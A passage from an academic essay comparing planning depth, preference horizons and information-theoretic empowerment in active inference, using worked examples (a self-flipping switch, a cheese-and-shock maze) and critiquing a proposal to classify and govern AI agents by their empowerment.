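Internal evidence can give the proposal a lower bound on how far ahead a network looks. Da Costa and colleagues' theorem can't, because it provides a correct description of an agent at every horizon. The chess experiment singles out information about the third move and shows that the first move depends on it, so the network looks at least that far ahead. A failed intervention doesn't give an upper bound, since the researchers may have altered the wrong numbers.

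The results also suggest that a system can have temporal depth even if nobody builds a model of the future into it. The Sokoban agent plausibly counts as purposeful by Beni and Friston's criterion, because it appears to form a route, reject it and choose another.

These experiments measure planning depth but can't establish a preference horizon. In an active inference model, a researcher can look up the prior preferences in a table. The chess network, the Sokoban agent and the language models have no explicit generative model, and so no such table. Leela's network, for example, learned to imitate moves that an earlier version had found by searching. It may represent a coming checkmate because that helped it imitate those moves, and a researcher can't tell from the decoded plan whether it prefers checkmate to any other result.

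The same problem arises with a decoded Sokoban route that ends with a box on a target. The route would look the same whether the agent valued the filled target, the solved level or just the pushing. Bush and colleagues changed the route the agent planned but not what the targets were worth to it. To test its preferences, researchers could tell the agent that one target no longer counts and see whether it changes its route before it has any experience of the new rule. Researchers who want to describe AI agents with active inference models would need this kind of evidence before specifying the agents' preferences.

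## Comparing planning depth with empowerment

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can influence, even when researchers can't establish what the agent prefers. Some active inference researchers now propose it as a measure of agency. Its definition includes a step count, which is easy to mistake for the agent's own horizon.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of how good a situation is for any creature or machine. A bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from social status and a person from money, and they noticed that all of these bring more options. They summed this up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In the board game Othello, for example, a player with more available moves is usually better off.

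To count options, they treat the agent's actions as a message and its later observations as what arrives at the other end of a noisy line. Empowerment is the most information the line can carry:

Eₙ = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; oₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are n consecutive actions, oₙ is the observation that follows the last of them, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits the observation gives about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose an action sequence. For n greater than 1, this quantity is called n-step empowerment.

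An agent whose actions make no difference to what it observes has zero bits of empowerment. If four actions each lead reliably to a different observation, the agent has two bits. If two of the four lead to the same observation, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

Measuring empowerment requires choosing which observations to count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. Both actions lead to the same observation if only the visible page counts, but to different observations if the feeling of the hand moving counts too.

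Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment, and explicitly not as a score for the controller that picks the actions. A chess grandmaster plans much further ahead than a player who moves at random, but in the same position both have the same one-move empowerment because they have the same legal moves.

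### A switch that flips by itself

A small example shows how empowerment and preferences diverge over time. An agent sets a switch on or off, and at each later step the switch flips by itself with probability 0.05. The agent looks at the switch once, τ steps after setting it. Its log-preference for "on" is 3 nats higher than for "off".

Setting the switch on instead of off raises the probability that it is on one step later from 0.05 to 0.95, a difference of 0.9. Each further step multiplies this difference by 0.9, so after τ steps it is 0.9^τ. The agent is equally uncertain about the switch after either action, so the actions' expected free energies differ only by the preference times this difference in probability, or 3 × 0.9^τ. The capacity from the single action to the later observation is 1 − H(f), where f = (1 − 0.9^τ)/2 is the probability that the switch has changed and H(f) is the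 uncertainty, in bits, of a coin with that bias.

| Steps until it looks (τ) | Difference in expected free energy | Probability of choosing "on" | Capacity from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 nats | 0.937 | 0.714 bits |
| 10 | 1.05 nats | 0.740 | 0.090 bits |
| 20 | 0.36 nats | 0.590 | 0.011 bits |

The probabilities assume a precision of 1. Capacity halves roughly every 3.3 steps, and the difference in expected free energy roughly every 6.6. At 20 steps the action conveys about a hundredth of a bit, but the agent is still more likely to choose "on".

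If the agent preferred "on" by 30 nats, the difference at 20 steps would be 3.65, more than the original agent's difference after one step. If it were indifferent, the difference would be zero at every delay. The capacities would be the same in all three cases because they don't depend on the agent's preference.

Low capacity limits how much a preference can matter. Suppose an agent's log-preferences at some step span R nats, and the capacity from its action to that step's observation is C bits. By Pinsker's inequality, no two actions can then differ in expected log-preference by more than R√(1.39C). For the switch at 20 steps, this limit is about 0.37, just above the actual difference. The limit can't be calculated from C alone because it also depends on R, which reflects how much the agent cares.

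The capacity from a single action is a natural way to measure the influence horizon, once we choose a threshold for an appreciable effect. The switch-setter's influence horizon is 9 steps with a threshold of 0.1 bits and 20 steps with a threshold of 0.01 bits.

Epistemic value rises the longer the agent waits after acting, while empowerment falls. Epistemic value is the mutual information between hidden states and observations under one policy, whereas empowerment is the mutual information between actions and observations across all policies. One step after setting the switch, the agent is nearly sure what it will see, so it gains only 0.286 bits by looking. After 20 steps, it gains 0.989 bits. Epistemic value doesn't affect the choice in this example, because it is the same after either action.

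### Who chooses n?

If the agent can now set the switch again at every step, only the last setting matters, so its n-step empowerment is 0.714 bits whether n is 1, 20 or 1,000. Each action wipes out the effects of the previous one, so the agent's influence horizon and horizon of concern are both one step. The analyst chooses n, so positive empowerment at n = 1,000 doesn't show that the agent's present action has effects 1,000 steps later.

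The result also depends on what the analyst counts as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues allow the outcome to be the whole sequence of observations instead of only the last one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the whole sequence of states and reports capacity in bits for the entire period. By that definition, the resettable switch provides 7.1 bits over 10 steps and 14.3 bits over 20. Two analysts could therefore report 0.7 and 14.3 bits for the same agent and switch over the same 20 steps.

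*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) calls the time horizon "the essential free parameter" of empowerment and finds that a characteristic horizon can also emerge from the dynamics alone. The switch's flip rate sets such a horizon because it determines how quickly an action's influence fades. But that horizon would be the same for any agent that used the switch.

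Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*, how much the choice of n matters in a maze of 100 cells, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Because the maze is deterministic, the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. With n = 1, only the walls right next to the agent matter, so an agent in a small enclosure with free cells around it scores the same as one in an open field. With n = 5, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells), and the map shows which places are central. With n = 100, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere.

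A longer horizon isn't always more informative, even though *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes n-step empowerment as a richer measure than one-step empowerment. If an agent can do anything from anywhere, its empowerment is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

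Discounting has a similar effect. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) maps empowerment in a space divided by a door. With a discount factor of 0.5, empowerment is high at the centres of the two sides as well as at the door. With a factor of 0.95, and no change in what the agent wants, empowerment follows the position of the door.

### Agents that seek empowerment

When an agent uses empowerment to decide what to do, n is more than the analyst's choice because it affects what the agent does. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) simulates such an agent in a building with four rooms. The agent works out the five-step empowerment it would have in each cell it could move to next, then moves to the cell with the most. The modellers chose five steps so that the agent could take other rooms into account without too much computing.

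Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, describe empowerment-driven agents and active inference agents in one formal framework. They separate three steps that active inference usually combines: inferring the consequences of each action sequence, scoring those consequences, and choosing an action from the scores. Expected free energy is one way to do the scoring. They show that a modeller can replace it with empowerment, or with another motive such as gaining knowledge, without changing the inference or the softmax used to choose an action.

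Their formula for empowerment shows the difference between temporal depth and planning depth unusually clearly. To choose k actions by the m-step empowerment they lead to, an agent needs a model that reaches k + m steps ahead. It compares policies over only the first k steps, because over the remaining m it measures how many options it would have instead of choosing among them. The agent in the four rooms has a planning depth of one and a temporal depth of six. An active inference agent can compare actions all the way to the end of its model, because it scores the predicted outcomes themselves.

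*Geometry of Friston's active inference* (Biehl, 2018), a shorter restatement of earlier work, sets the last step of the generative model separately from the motive. Two agents with identical models could therefore seek different things, one upright leaves on day 20 and the other as many options as possible.

Biehl and colleagues mostly leave out the preference term of expected free energy, because it expresses goals that someone specifies from outside. They note that it could be added to any of the other motives. Without the preference term, an empowerment seeker can behave very differently from an agent with a goal. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment seeker won't seek a desired state unless that state also offers many options.

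### Outcomes that no policy can change

Empowerment has one firm connection to how far ahead an agent cares. If nothing the agent could do would change the outcome at some step, its empowerment over that outcome is zero, and its preferences about the outcome can't affect its choices.

To prove this, suppose that in the agent's model every policy gives the outcomes at step τ the same probabilities, q. The risk at step τ is then KL[q ‖ C(o_τ)] under every policy. Call this number k, and call the rest of the score R(π). The softmax gives

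P(π) = exp[−γ(R(π) + k)] / Σ exp[−γ(R(π′) + k)] = exp[−γR(π)] / Σ exp[−γR(π′)]

because the factor exp(−γk) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The preferences at step τ enter only through k, so the agent would choose in the same way if they were reversed or if it had none. Someone who dreads the death of the Sun, but whose model contains no way of affecting it, makes the same choices as someone who doesn't mind, as far as that outcome is concerned.

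The condition holds for every policy of τ steps exactly when the agent's τ-step empowerment, calculated from its own model, is zero. Zero empowerment at a given time therefore rules out concern about that time. Positive empowerment doesn't establish concern, because the agent may be indifferent to what it can influence, or its influence may not help satisfy its preferences. For example, suppose an agent likes red and blue equally, dislikes green, and can change only whether a lamp shows red or blue. It can influence the lamp and has a preference about its color, but that preference gives it no reason to choose one action over the other.

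Step τ can still affect the choice through ambiguity. Suppose a woman chooses between two rooms, each with a lamp that will show red or green with equal probability. In the first room, the lamp picks a colour at random when she looks. In the second, it shows the result of an earlier coin toss, a hidden state she can learn about. The outcome probabilities, and therefore the risk, are the same in both rooms. The ambiguity is 0.693 nats in the first and zero in the second, so with a precision of 1 she enters the second room with probability 2/3. That probability depends on the ambiguity at step τ, but it would be the same whether she loved green or hated it.

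The proof also assumes that the score is added up step by step, as in the version of expected free energy that Biehl and colleagues reconstruct from earlier work by Friston. It can fail when preferences are about whole paths, which Da Costa and colleagues allow. For example, suppose a man calls heads or tails at step 1, before a coin with a 70% chance of heads lands at step 2. He can't influence the coin, but if he prefers paths on which his call matches it, he will still tend to call heads. A modeller could restore the proof by making "he wins" an outcome at step 2, since the man's call changes the probability of winning.

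### Three values from one maze

Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston and Polani, propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems. They call an action agentic if it comes from the agent's beliefs and desires, it follows rationally from the agent's model of the world, and an observer can explain it by those internal states. They borrow their method from psychiatry, where researchers build models that reproduce a patient's symptoms and ask which model settings account for them.

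Wilson and colleagues used the cheese-and-shock maze as their test case, with an agent that plans one step ahead and chooses between left, right and the cue. They fixed the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, then calculated its one-step empowerment in three situations.

| Situation | What the agent expects to observe | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | left or right: cheese or shock, equally likely; cue: an arrow pointing either way | 1 bit |
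| In an arm | the same thing again, whatever it does | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | cheese, shock or the arrow, depending on the action | 1.585 bits |

At the start, left and right count as a single option because the agent expects the same outcomes from both. After seeing the cue, the agent can distinguish them, which raises empowerment to the maximum possible with three actions. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, so an agent that minimises expected free energy needs no separate drive to seek empowerment. They label the three situations intermediate, low and high agency.

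Salge and colleagues cite a proof that an agent that knows which situation it is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that doesn't. This supports only part of the link between exploring and empowerment, because the proof compares knowing with not knowing in the same set of situations, and exploring usually also changes the agent's situation. If a door locked behind the agent at the cue, the agent would learn where the cheese was, but its empowerment would fall from one bit to zero because it would see the same arrow from then on, whatever it did.

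The agent's visit to the cue also depends on how the modellers described the hidden states. In their model, whether an arm contains cheese or a shock is pure chance, so entering an arm gives no information, while visiting the cue gives one bit. Yet finding cheese in the left arm shows its location as surely as an arrow does. If the hidden state were the location of the cheese, all three first moves would have an epistemic value of one bit. An agent that liked cheese as much as it disliked shocks, and valued seeing an arrow exactly halfway between the two, would then score the three moves equally and visit the cue only a third of the time.

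The difference between the start and the cue disappears if empowerment is calculated over two steps and the agent can react to what it sees. Most work on empowerment uses open-loop action sequences, which the agent fixes in advance. In the closed-loop version, later actions can depend on observations, much as in sophisticated inference. From the start of the maze, the agent could guarantee that it ends with cheese, a shock or an arrow by visiting the cue and then acting on it, so its two-step closed-loop empowerment there is already 1.585 bits. Whether the agent begins with intermediate or high agency therefore depends on the horizon and version of empowerment the analyst chooses.

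### Believed and actual influence

Wilson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of actions, and subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent expects. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing has subjective empowerment over the lights but no objective empowerment. Subjective empowerment is the relevant kind for explaining why she presses it. The two coincide in the maze because the agent's beliefs are correct.

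Potential empowerment assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, while actual empowerment accounts for how its preferences narrow the choice. In Polani's example, a footballer with the ball can send it to many places, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", meaning what an agent can really do given both its mistakes and its preferences. They have no working definition of it, so they use subjective potential empowerment in the maze.

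Both potential and actual empowerment fit badly with their definition of agency. Potential empowerment doesn't depend on desires. An agent that sought the shock or moved at random would have the same 0, 1 and 1.585 bits in the three situations. An agent that planned two steps ahead would too, so these values don't measure planning depth either.

Actual empowerment takes an agent's desires into account, but strong desires lower it. One way to calculate it is to use the agent's own choice probabilities instead of the ones that maximise the information. For the switch one step later, the agent that prefers "on" by 3 nats then has 0.20 bits, while an indifferent agent has the full 0.714 bits. An agent that knew exactly what it wanted would have no agency by this measure. Wilson and colleagues point out that an agent that always goes to the cue and then to the cheese would have zero actual empowerment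 throughout.

The trap raises a similar problem for potential empowerment. The agent's best plan ends in the arm with the cheese, where its empowerment is zero bits, so by this measure it loses all its agency when it gets what it wants. If the task continued, an agent that maximised empowerment would never go to the cheese, because it would stay at the cue to keep the cheese within reach.

### Does more empowerment call for different controls?

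Wilson and colleagues use the three values to suggest how to govern AI systems. Agents with zero bits respond only to physical constraints, while agents between zero and their maximum also respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences. Agents at their maximum, in their view, need to be governed from the inside, through social norms or influence on their preferences.

The maze example gives no evidence about which controls work, because nobody tried to control the agent in it. The cancellation argument does give some support to the claim about zero bits. In the trap, the agent expects the same observation from every action, so new preferences can't change what it does.

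The claim about the most empowered agents is much weaker. After the agent has seen the cue and reached 1.585 bits, someone could wall off both arms. The agent would be unable to reach the cheese and its empowerment would fall to zero, so a physical constraint works on it as well as on any other agent. Wilson and colleagues could reply that an agent in the real world, with many more options, would find a way around most walls. That is plausible, but their categories depend on how close an agent is to its own maximum empowerment, not on how many options it has. A heating controller that can turn a boiler on or off, and reliably senses the result, has one bit, which is the maximum for two actions. It would therefore count as highly agentic and in need of social norms, while the agent at the start of the maze has the same one bit and counts as intermediate.

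Wilson and colleagues also propose counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, which would bring empowerment closer to care. They noticed that in the T-maze in pymdp, a software package for active inference, the agent observes its position, its reward and the context all at once. These combine into 24 possible observations, and since each action leads to a different set of them, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Counting only the reward, the one kind of observation the agent has preferences about here, would again give 1 bit at the start, 0 bits in an arm and 1.585 bits after the cue.

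With this change, an agent that was indifferent to the switch would have no empowerment over it, which seems right for a measure meant to reflect desires. But an agent that preferred "on" by 3 nats and one that preferred it by 30 would still have the same empowerment at every delay. To find out how much the state of the switch in 20 steps influences each agent's present choice, a researcher would still have to measure how strong the agent's preferences are and how far ahead it plans.
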